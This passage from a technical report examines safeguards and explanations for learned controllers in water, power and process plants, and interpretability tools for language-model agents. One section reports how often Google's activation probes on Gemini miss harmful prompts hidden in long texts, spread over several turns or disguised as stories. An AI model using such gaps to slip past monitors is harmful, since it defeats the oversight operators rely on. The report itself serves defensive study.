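They then searched for small changes to the inputs that would make the neural network issue a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states, they found eight such cases for one arrangement of the microgrid, and six and five for the other two. All of them led to violations when the neural network ran alone, and none did with the monitor and fallback in place. In ordinary runs the monitor never switched to the fallback, so the plant kept the full benefit of the neural network. In the simplest arrangement, the network settled the voltage in 68 milliseconds, compared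 with 102 for the fallback.

The proof applies to the equations from which the team derived h. When the team compared these equations with a detailed power simulator, voltages differed by at most 0.21 percent. They did not test a physical microgrid, and they left noise and other uncertainty to future work. Every version of the architecture is limited by its dependence on a model. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), any safe switching rule is constrained by how well engineers can describe the region from which the fallback can recover.

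### Filters that alter a command

Switching to a fallback controller takes the learned controller out of the loop, while an action filter leaves it in and changes only the commands that would break a limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that process plants typically require a controller to respect its limits at every time step. Training usually controls violations only on average, so these plants need a safeguard of this kind.

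One kind of filter uses a control barrier function, which works like a barrier certificate but restricts the commands themselves. For the balancing tank, h can be the distance from the water to the brim, 5 minus the level. The filter requires that

rate of rise ≤ k × (5 − level).

With k set to 0.01 per second, the water may rise by up to 1 centimetre a second at 4.0 metres, by up to half a centimetre a second at 4.5 metres, and not at all at 5 metres. Suppose the level is 4.5 metres, 30 litres per second are flowing out, and the learned controller commands an inflow of 100 litres per second. The level would rise by 1.4 centimetres a second, so the filter reduces the command to 55 litres per second, the nearest value that meets the condition. It would leave any lower command unchanged.

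This calculation assumes that the reading is current and that the pump responds at once. If the filter's readings were 60 seconds old, a controller that always commanded the most the filter allowed would raise the water from a steady 4.0 metres to over the brim in just under two minutes, even though every command met the condition as the filter calculated it.

Where a controller chooses from a list of separate actions, such as disconnecting one power line or another, engineers can use a shield. It simulates the proposed action and vetoes it if the result would break a limit. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tried this on a small simulated grid after forcing a line out of service. The shield looked one step ahead and required the load on every line to stay at or below 1, the line's thermal limit. Each run lasted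 at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. The averages over 20 runs were:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| The same with a shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with a shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival, but the peak load was still 14 percent above the limit. This is probably because the program took no action whenever the shield vetoed one, which does not relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. In the two-level controller, a learned policy chose among broader actions and a second layer checked them. This controller rarely proposed an action that the shield had to block.

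This evidence is weak because the preprint describes the response to a veto in two incompatible ways, and because on a larger grid every version, including the one with no shield, survived all 200 steps. On that grid, the version with only the shield had a slightly higher peak load, 0.91 against 0.88.

Adding a safety filter to a stable controller can cause endless oscillations, trajectories that grow without bound, or unwanted resting points, according to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026). For example, a vehicle heading for a target behind an obstacle might stop in front of the obstacle and stay there, meeting the safety condition but never reaching the target. Engineers therefore have to test the controller and the filter together.

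### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

Simplex monitors and filters need a model of the plant, but other monitors need only data. They compare what the controller receives now with what it received in training. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Barnett and colleagues' review of 136 papers, defines data drift as a shift in the inputs away from the training data, as when a new factory raises the town's demand. It defines concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For example, if the pump wears, the same speed delivers less water, even though the level, the hour and the electricity price all look normal. Inputs that lie far outside the training data are called out-of-distribution.

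The correct output is often unknown while a system is running, so engineers commonly use drift as a proxy for poor performance. The proxy is imperfect because the controller may cope well with the factory, and the worn pump may go unnoticed. Forecasting models are easier to check, because the water company can compare yesterday's forecast with what the town used.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested how well detectors of unfamiliar inputs work on learned controllers. It set each detector's threshold to flag 95 percent of abnormal time steps, then measured how many normal steps the detector also flagged. The best detector flagged 37.8 percent of normal steps, averaged over nine kinds of anomaly. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 12.8 percent for a newer method. Part of that gap comes from differences between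 the tests, because the detector that flagged 37.8 percent in the first set of tests flagged only 22 percent in the second.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. When the second team allowed alarms on about 5 percent of normal steps, a detector based on time series took 39 steps on average to raise an alarm. For a controller that acts every five minutes, like Google's cooling system, 39 steps would take more than three hours.

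Results from particle physics suggest that even 1 percent is a demanding target. Physicists at the ATLAS experiment at CERN have to find short blocks of data that their equipment recorded badly. In *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), the best learned detector found 36 percent of the bad blocks when false alarms were held to about 1 percent, or 43 percent when it also used the neighbouring blocks. Detectors that learned normal behaviour from other runs found only 1 to 3 percent, because healthy runs differ so much from one another.

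That result is a reason to compare this afternoon's data with this morning's, but the comparison would miss slow change. If the town's demand grows by 2 percent a month, ordinary differences between days hide the growth in any one week, although demand is 27 percent higher after a year. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several time frames to catch both sudden changes and gradual shifts.

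None of this helps much when a sensor is wrong but its readings look normal. The hilltop tank's sensor, stuck at 4.0 metres, would send the detector the tank's most typical reading. A more elaborate detector that checks how the level responds to each command may also miss the fault, because the level would hold steady at 4.0 metres if the town were drawing exactly as much water as the pump delivers.

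Simplex monitors and filters share this weakness. If the balancing tank's sensor sticks at 4.0 metres, the monitor never receives a reading of 4.4, and the filter keeps allowing a rise of 1 centimetre a second while the tank overflows. A second measurement would expose the fault, as in the hilltop tank, and so would opening the hatch and looking. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses.

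### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks the plant once a minute and one interval in 10,000 contains a fault, or about one a week. The monitor catches 99 percent of faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal intervals. In a million intervals there are 100 faults, of which it catches 99. There are also 999,900 normal intervals, of which it flags 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

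99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.0098,

or about one in a hundred. The monitor is right 99 percent of the time in both kinds of interval, but the normal ones outnumber the faults so heavily that their few errors swamp the real alarms. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones for this reason.

Putting the measured error rates into the same calculation gives worse results. They come from other systems, so the figures show only the size of the problem:

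| Monitor | Faults caught | Normal intervals flagged | False alarms per day | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 99% | 1% | 14 | 1 in 102 |
| Best on the particle-detector data | 43% | 1% | 14 | 1 in 230 |
| Newer method for learned controllers | 95% | 12.8% | 184 | 1 in 1,350 |
| Best in *OOD-RL-Bench* | 95% | 37.8% | 544 | 1 in 4,000 |

The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If it switches the pump to a good fallback controller for a minute, 14 false alarms a day waste a little electricity. If it shuts down a chemical plant, one a month may be too many. If it goes to an operator, it adds to the other alarms on the screen.

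Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when a second monitor also detects a fault. If the second has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, the pair wrongly flags one normal interval in 10,000 and catches 98 percent of faults, so about half of its alarms are real. Two monitors that read the same level sensor would not have independent errors.

The other common remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. But false alarms tend to cluster, because on a very hot day every interval looks unusual, so three in a row are more likely than the one in a million expected if they occurred independently. In the balancing tank, waiting for two further readings 10 seconds apart would also add 20 seconds to the delay and lower the switching level from 4.4 metres to 4.0.

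### Whether safety requires knowing why

When an alarm sounds or the fallback takes over, the operator knows that something came close to a limit, but not why the learned controller took it there. The reason matters when deciding whether to reconnect the controller. If the cause was a single corrupted reading, the problem may never recur, but a controller that overfills the tank whenever electricity is free will do so again on the next windy night.

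Engineers also cannot tell from a monitor's record what the controller will do in a state it has not yet met. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict this before deployment, using simulations of a paper mill and of a standard test case for chemical plants. Its method searches for the combinations of sensor noise, delay and drift at which a trained controller begins to fail, then approves the controller, rejects it, or leaves the plant on a conventional fallback. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4 percent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative. The statistical guarantee covers only the mix of conditions that the engineers specify in advance.

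Some engineers would reply that safety doesn't depend on knowing any of this. A float switch cuts the power without any information about why the water is high, and the microgrid's fallback contained every dangerous command that Damare and colleagues could provoke, although nobody had explained the neural network. Ullrich and colleagues note that replacing an AI system with a traditional one at a safety threshold works across many applications but limits what the AI can do, which for the balancing tank means that it can't use the top 60 centimetres.

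The reply is convincing for plants with a known safe action, such as a tank where stopping the pump always prevents an overflow. A power grid has no such action, since switching it off is the failure to be avoided. A distillation column has none either, because cutting the heat or the feed upsets purities and liquid levels throughout. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a safety gate on a simulated column. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the column's two products. The gate copied the state of the simulated plant, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the new targets, and checked nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If any check failed, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last targets it had accepted.

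The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. In 318 cases it replaced a target that differed from the specification. In 221 it blocked the specification and replaced it with the same specification, because the required purity of 99 percent was exactly equal to one of the gate's limits and the simulated column slightly exceeded it. In the other 51 there was no earlier target to keep, and the run ended. At one operating condition, all 50 runs ended this way at the first decision, before any disturbance had reached the column.

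A slower failure is more relevant to whether the reasons matter. After an increase in feed, the purities drifted, and in six of ten runs without the gate, the language model adopted the drifted values as its new targets. With the gate in place, the first such proposals were still accepted because each one looked safe for the next 30 minutes. The gate intervened only when the drift neared a limit. It then held the column near that limit, which cut the median accumulated error from 6.4 to 0.49 but did not return the column to specification. The last accepted targets had also drifted, and when the model later proposed returning to the specification, the gate blocked the proposal as physically infeasible.

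In this experiment, a gate that ignored reasons limited the damage, and a verified fallback that could steer the column back to its specification might have done better. Rosenthal stopped the drift itself by finding its cause, which was that the model treated the column's current state as its target. He changed one line of the model's instructions, and the share of runs that drifted fell from six in ten to none.

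## Explaining the decisions of forecasting models and learned controllers

Rosenthal could stop the drift in the simulated distillation column by rewording an instruction, because a language model takes instructions in plain English. Forecasting models and learned controllers have no plain-English instructions to reword. To find out why one of them produced a particular number, engineers run further calculations on it and call the results explanations.

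### Dividing a command among the inputs

Feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to an output. The most popular version uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. This version treats the model's inputs as the players and divides the difference between the actual output and a reference output among them.

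Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in a group S have their actual values and all the others have reference values. The Shapley value of input i is an average of what i adds to every group that lacks it:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs and |S| is the size of the group. The weights are those that result from switching the inputs from reference to actual values one at a time, in random order. The values of all the inputs add up to the whole difference.

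Take the small pump controller from the earlier proof, and suppose the water is 1 metre low and the demand forecast is 0.8. The reference is a tank at its setpoint with a forecast of 0.4. The network's formulas give:

| Inputs at their actual values | Pump flow (litres per second) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Level only | 170 |
| Forecast only | 50 |
| Both | 190 |

The level adds 120 litres per second when it switches first and 140 when it switches second, so its Shapley value is the average, 130. The forecast adds 0 when it switches first and 20 when it switches second, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the 140 litres per second above the reference.

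An operator could easily misread that 10 as the amount the flow would fall if the forecast dropped back to 0.4 while the water stayed 1 metre low. The flow would actually fall by 20. The attributions also depend on the reference. If the reference tank is half a metre below its setpoint, the level gets 77.5 and the forecast 22.5. This raises the forecast's share from 7 to 23 percent, although the controller and its command are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on such choices. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

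Correlated sensors cause a worse problem. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, A and B, that always agree while both are working. They read a and b metres below the setpoint. The three controllers in this table all command 200 litres per second when the water is half a metre low, and no record of normal operation could tell them apart:

| Command | Credit to A | Credit to B | Command if A sticks at the setpoint |
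|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 200a | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 + 100a + 100b | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 100 + 600a − 400b | 300 | −200 | below zero, so the pump stops |

Training could produce any of these three cases, so the split of credit between the sensors is arbitrary, but it does show how the controller would respond if the sensors disagreed. These figures come from the marginal version of the Shapley value, which replaces a missing input with a typical value regardless of what the other sensor reads. The conditional version fills in what the remaining inputs imply. Since B's reading reveals A's, it gives each sensor 50 in all three cases, including the one where the controller ignores B. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that the marginal version is suited to understanding the function itself, and the conditional version to understanding what information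 the output depends on. Software that reports a "SHAP value", the common name for a Shapley attribution, may use either.

The marginal version runs the controller on combinations of readings that the training data may never have contained, such as one sensor reading the setpoint and the other reading half a metre below it. A real network's response to such combinations could be meaningless.

### Attribution in water treatment and compressed air

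Researchers can measure how often attribution finds the right device by attacking a known one. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) reports such a test on recordings from a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators. A neural network trained to detect attacks from ten seconds of data at a time caught 21 of 28. For each detected attack, the researchers took the device with the highest attribution as the suspect. The standard method, which scores every reading separately and adds up the scores for each device, identified the right device in 6 cases. The paper's own method, which scores all the readings from a device as a single unit, identified it in 14. When the task was only to identify which of the plant's six processes was under attack, the standard method was right 8 times and the paper's method 19.

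An operator who relied on the better method would have gone to the wrong device in a third of the detected attacks. In one, someone had attacked valve MV303, but the method attributed the attack mostly to another valve, MV301. The seven undetected attacks produced no explanation. A single case in which the highlighted sensors look right, such as the attack window plotted in *ASTRO* (2026), does not show how often the explanations are correct.

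The test also mixes the question of whether an attribution correctly explains the detector with the question of whether it locates the attack. If the detector noticed an attack through its effect on a pump downstream, a faithful attribution would name the pump, whose reading the detector used, rather than the component that was attacked.

In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) simulated two sensors whose normal readings had a correlation of 0.8, and added a fault to one of them. The Shapley test, meant to locate the faulty sensor, also flagged the healthy one, with a probability that approached one as the fault grew. This happened because the Shapley value averages how unusual a reading is on its own and how unusual it is given the other sensor's reading. The healthy reading was normal on its own but very unlikely given the faulty one. In their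 formula, a large fault still gives the faulty sensor about twice the score of the healthy one, so a technician who checked the highest scorer first would find the fault, but one who replaced every sensor above the threshold would discard a working sensor. Checking each sensor only against its own normal range avoided the error, and Blum and colleagues proved that for independent sensors this simpler check is exactly as accurate as the Shapley test.

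In process control, there is usually no known cause to check an explanation against. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for three air compressors at a tool factory and explained it in several ways. Two of the methods were Shapley values and gradients; a gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Both mostly showed that the controller relied on the system's pressure and then on the demand forecast. In one arrangement, however, Shapley values ranked the current output of one compressor above the first forecast value, while gradients ranked it below.

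Bezold and colleagues treat the result as evidence that the controller is plausible, because a good engineer would also watch pressure and demand. This check is reasonable but weak. They computed the attributions on randomly sampled states, not on those the factory visits. They also computed them for the compressors' total output, so the values cannot show why the controller started one machine and not another. When they explained a controller after only five rounds of training, the output of one compressor ranked first. They conclude that attributions mean little until a controller performs well. Another reading is that the attribution worked, because it revealed that the controller was bad.

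### A decision tree that imitates the controller

A decision tree for the tank might test whether the water is below 3.5 metres, then whether forecast demand is above 0.7, and then set the pump to 180 litres per second. If a tree gives the same commands as a neural network, an engineer can read the tree instead. The tree shows the general rule the controller follows, which attribution for a single command does not.

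Fitting the tree only to recordings of the network at work goes wrong because the tree's small errors lead the plant into states that the network never visited, where the tree has learned nothing. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced a widely used procedure called VIPER that deals with this. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes its steps:

1. Run the plant, normally in simulation, under the current tree and record the states it reaches.
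2. Look up what the neural network would have commanded in each of those states, and add the answers to the training data.
3. Give more weight to states where a wrong command would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree, repeat, and keep the best one.

The weight in step 3 is V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if the network first takes action a. When the tank is half full, running the pump at the worst speed for one minute barely reduces the expected reward, so the weight is small. Near the brim, doing so causes an overflow, so the weight is large.

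The weighting helps, but a tree with few branches still leaves out some of the network's behaviour. Suppose the water is within 30 centimetres of the brim for one minute in every thousand. A tree that gives the wrong command in all of those minutes can still agree with the network 99.9 percent of the time. An engineer should therefore check how often the two agree in the dangerous states.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that controlled a simulated grid with 14 substations. The network chose among 219 ways of switching equipment between connections to relieve overloaded lines. They fitted the tree, which had 100 leaves, only to the network's choices in stressed states, where at least one line carried more than 85 percent of its limit. In test states from this data, the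 tree picked the network's favourite action 78.3 percent of the time and one of its top three 99.9 percent of the time. Two actions dominated the network's choices, which made them easier to match than if they had been spread evenly across all 219.

The tree then ran the grid better than the network it had imitated. It completed 59 of 100 three-week episodes, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for doing nothing. This is probably because the network was only partly trained and sometimes still picked inferior actions at random, whereas the tree always chose the same action in the same state.

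The tree did better than the network by acting differently, which makes it a better controller but a worse explanation of the network. To compare what the two relied on, Dmitruka and Freivalds scrambled one input at a time and measured the effect. The network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree mainly on how the equipment was connected. An engineer who read the tree to understand the network would therefore have misunderstood what the network responds to.

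### The smallest change that would alter the command

Operators often want to know why the controller did one thing and not another. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the controller would have issued a different command. To find one, a program searches for an input x′ that changes the controller's output in the way the operator asked about while staying as close as possible to the actual input x.

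Suppose the water in the tank is 0.8 metres low, the forecast is 0.8 and the small network commands 160 litres per second. The operator asks why the command isn't 150 or less. In this region the network's formula is 150x₁ + 50x₂, so the command would fall to 150 if the water were 6.7 centimetres higher or the forecast were 0.6. If the program measures level in metres and minimises the straight-line distance, the closest case that gives 150 has a level 6 centimetres higher and a forecast of 0.78. If it measures level in centimetres, the closest case has a forecast of 0.6 and practically the same level. The change of unit changes the explanation from "the water was low" to "the forecast was high", so a sensible program scales each input by how much it normally varies.

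The nearest counterfactual may also be physically impossible. If the controller reads a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank as well as the level sensor, the search might raise the level by 6 centimetres and leave the pressure unchanged, even though the pressure depends on the level. In a power grid, the flow on each line follows from generation, demand and the positions of the switches, so an operator cannot bring about a counterfactual in which one line carries 70 percent of its limit instead of 95 and everything else stays the same. Limiting the search to recorded or simulated states avoids this, though the closest such state may be far from the actual one.

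A small counterfactual can also reveal a fault in the controller. If a 2-millimetre change in the sensor reading would have halved the pump's flow, the command depends on sensor noise.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) changes the controller's command instead of its inputs. It holds a different action for a period, or substitutes a simple on-off rule, and compares the future states and rewards with those under the learned controller. The comparison shows what the controller's decision achieved, to the extent that the model of the plant is accurate, but not what caused the decision.

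Evidence from real plants is scarce. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactuals for reinforcement learning have so far been applied only in simplified environments, such as grid puzzles and Atari games. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes somewhat further. Its method handles continuous commands, such as insulin doses, and can be constrained by fixed rules about which doses to give.

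### Whether explanations help people catch a wrong command

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the person who reads it. However, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* cites controlled studies in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of an agent's behaviour.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an image-recognition study in which participants saw a few examples of a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Some saw explanations with the examples, some saw none, and a control group saw maps that showed what stood out in each picture but contained no information about the classifier. These uninformative maps made people worse at predicting its decisions, which suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. One scenario, with 242 participants, used a classifier that sorted wolves from huskies,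 a standard test of whether people can detect that a model relies on the wrong cue. The study did not take place in a control room, but an operator is in a similar position when an attribution points to valve MV301 and the attack is on MV303.

An experiment on whether explanations help people reject bad advice has to include bad advice and report the responses to it separately. Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 recommendations are right. Without explanations, operators accept 80 percent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, so they make 77 good decisions. With explanations, they find every recommendation more convincing and accept 95 percent of both kinds, so they make 86. The explanations seem to have helped, but the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject has fallen from 50 percent to 5 percent. In infrastructure, those few wrong recommendations can matter more than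 all the others.

The experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has the right structure for testing explanations, although its subject is fact-checking. It combines two kinds of explanation, or no explanation, with correct or incorrect AI advice and high or low stated certainty. Participants have limited time and can use the AI's verdict or do more research. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) sets a task closer to fault-finding, in which 70 people recruited online look for what caused an agent to behave unexpectedly. It measures their trust and satisfaction separately from whether they find the cause. A comparable test for infrastructure would give trained operators a simulated plant with a controller that is occasionally wrong.

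In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an "open question" whether explainability techniques would be adequate for operational technology (OT). They note that these tools are meant to help AI developers understand a model. A developer who gets a strange attribution can change the inputs, rerun the controller and see whether the attribution holds up, but an operator responding to an alarm has to accept or disregard it without testing it. On the present evidence, explanations belong in design reviews and investigations, and a plant should not count them as a safeguard in live operation.

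An AI system can also present several possible actions, with evidence for and against each, instead of defending a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, GridOptions, which is in use in a grid operator's control room and is meant to prevent both over-reliance on the AI and needless rejection of it. This approach seems sensible because the operator has to compare options and cannot simply press "accept", but it needs the same kind of test, with some of the evidence wrong.

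### Using a controller that people can read from the start

If the tree itself runs the plant, there is no need to check whether it matches a neural network. The path through its tests is the exact reason for each command. The tree is also easier to check, because an engineer can confirm that a 100-leaf tree never commands more than 220 litres per second by reading 100 numbers, whereas even the two-unit network needed a proof with two cases. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to explore interpretable models where possible.

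The main objection to decision-tree controllers is that they perform worse. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a trade-off between a tree's size and its performance. Trees also give jerky commands, because every state that reaches the same leaf gets the same command. If a tree pumps 120 litres per second when the water level is below the setpoint and 80 when it is above, while the town draws 100, the level keeps crossing the setpoint and the pump never settles. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a shallow tree that replaced a neural controller kept a 100 percent success rate, but the paper also measured cycling and rapid switching, which a success rate can hide.

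The tree performed best in the grid experiment, but the result is inconclusive because a fully trained network might have beaten it. The tree also briefly pushed one line above 120 percent of its limit in an episode it completed, and Dmitruka and Freivalds regard the tree as a candidate that would still need action filters and a fallback.

A plant's existing control rules are usually readable, so keeping them gives up at most the energy a neural network would have saved. This limit is already known for many plants. It was about 4 percent of the energy on a representative day for the air compressors, and 9 and 13 percent in the two buildings with learned cooling. If a readable tree recovers half of that saving, the other half will often be too little to justify the neural network's extra risk in a plant where a bad command could hurt people.

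The argument is weaker where no simple rule works. Doing nothing on the 14-substation grid failed in 97 of 100 episodes, and the tree that did better needed up to 18 tests to reach a command. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can always list the rules behind a deep tree's action, but a person cannot work through them unaided. A national grid has thousands of substations, and a tree large enough to control the whole grid might be no easier for an operator to follow than the neural network it replaced.

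## Reading the internal state of language-model agents

A decision tree can replace a neural network that sets pump speeds, but it cannot read an outage log or a dispatcher's message. Software that acts on such documents usually contains a language model. To investigate why the model made a particular proposal, engineers can examine its activations. The tools for interpreting these activations range from a single weighted sum to a second language model that describes them in English.

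### A breaker and a postponed outage

In a hypothetical case, a grid company's agent reads the outage log, the dispatchers' messages and exported SCADA data, and proposes switching actions to an operator. The log lists line 12 as out of service for maintenance from 9:00. A message at 8:40 postponed the work, so the line is still carrying power. At 10:15 the agent proposes opening the breaker at one end of the line.

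Opening the breaker would interrupt nothing if line 12 were out of service, but the line is live, so its power would shift onto neighbouring lines and might overload them. The operator can see this from the current measurement and reject the proposal without knowing anything about activations. The engineer wants to know whether the agent represents line 12 as already out of service. If it does, it has missed the postponement, and its other proposals that morning may rest on the same error. If it represents the line as live, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in how it estimates the load on the neighbouring lines.

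### Linear probes

A linear probe takes the activations x that one layer computed for one token, multiplies each by a learned weight, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A toy layer with three activations might produce x = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4). With weights w = (2, 1, −1) and b = −0.5, the weighted sum plus b is 0.7, and the probe gives a probability of 0.67 that the agent represents the line as out of service.

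To train the probe, the engineer could write 2,000 short logs, half of them describing a line that is out of service, and record the model's activations on each. Software then adjusts w and b to maximize the probability the probe assigns to the correct labels. If every log in the "out of service" half contains the word "maintenance", the probe may learn to detect that word. It would then give a high probability for line 12 even if the agent had fully accounted for the postponement. The training and test logs should therefore include examples of postponed outages, lines that returned to service early, and outages on other lines.

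A probe also detects only what the engineer trained it to detect. One that detects outages will not show that the agent has confused line 12 with line 21.

The agent's log and messages contain thousands of tokens, so the engineer has to combine their scores. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose a positive average means an outage, the ten tokens that describe the outage each score 8, and every other token scores −1. In a 50-token message the average is 0.8, so the probe detects the outage. In a 1,000-token log the average is −0.91, and the probe misses it.

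### Probes in production at Google DeepMind

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem on a large scale. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected for further experiments takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest window, so a short passage still stands out in a long text. They trained it only on short prompts and then compared it with a plain averaging probe and with a classifier made by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge the prompt:

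| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks within long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
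| Attacks that an AI disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe that averaged scores across tokens missed nearly every attack in long prompts, although it caught most of those in short prompts. Using the highest token score instead solves this but can cause false alarms, because a longer text has more tokens that might score high by chance. One such probe flagged 82 percent of the ordinary long prompts. The selected probe avoided both errors but still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and two-fifths of the disguised ones.

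The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model judge, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. When the probe classified the clear cases and the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide. These results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini while customers use it.

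This is good evidence that probes can run in a busy service, but weaker evidence that one would work for the breaker. Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect what a user is asking for, and did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a model's own output. The agent's view of line 12 may also change as it reads. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at predicting two large models' final answers partway through their reasoning, while probes that pooled information from many tokens succeeded.

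### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a question in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from the activations alone, and then describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. It has two parts:

f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder turns the activations x into a list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the activations as x̂. Training minimises the loss

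L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

usually with every decoder direction fixed at length one. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

This balance can erase exactly what the engineer is looking for. Suppose the agent's activations have a strength of 3.0 along a direction for "line 12 outage" and 0.4 along a perpendicular direction for "work postponed". With λ = 1, the loss for a feature of true strength a is (a − f)² + f, which is smallest when f = a − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The autoencoder therefore reports an outage of strength 2.5 and no postponement. The part it leaves out is

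(0.5² + 0.4²) / (3.0² + 0.4²) = 0.41 / 9.16,

or 4.5 percent. An engineer who learned that the autoencoder explains more than 95 percent of the activations would have little reason to suspect that it had lost the one fact that mattered. Some newer designs allow a fixed number of active features instead of penalising their strength. This avoids the shrinkage, but it can still drop a weak feature.

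The features are also unlabeled. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and similar tools "don't speak for themselves". Someone has to read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, or have a language model do so, and decide what those texts have in common. The dictionary may have no feature for "line out of service". It might have separate ones for planned maintenance and storm damage, or one that responds equally to closed roads and disconnected power lines.

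Agents that write hundreds of tokens before each action are also harder to interpret, because the autoencoder produces a separate list of features for every token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on averaging over a whole conversational turn, but describes its contents as preliminary results like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

The main advantage of inspecting features over using a probe is that the engineer may find something unexpected. For example, a feature for "training exercise" might be active while the agent proposes opening a real breaker. The engineer would want to know this, but nobody would have trained a probe to detect it.

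### Attribution graphs

A list of features shows what is present in the activations, but not how the agent arrived at its proposal. An attribution graph traces a single output back through the features that contributed to it. To build one, a program replaces parts of the network with sparse features, runs the agent's prompt, and calculates how much each feature added to the features in later layers and to the final output. The model's attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the program holds it fixed so that each contribution is the strength of a feature multiplied by the weight of its connection.

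Suppose the agent's score for the word "open" is 3.5. The graph might trace 2.0 of this to a feature for "line 12 out of service" and 0.9 to a dispatcher's request to isolate equipment. The remaining 0.6, or 17 percent of the score, is unexplained. It comes from error nodes, which stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce. If error nodes supply 17 percent at each of four steps back through the graph, the engineer can trace only 0.83⁴, or 47 percent, of the score to the log through named features.

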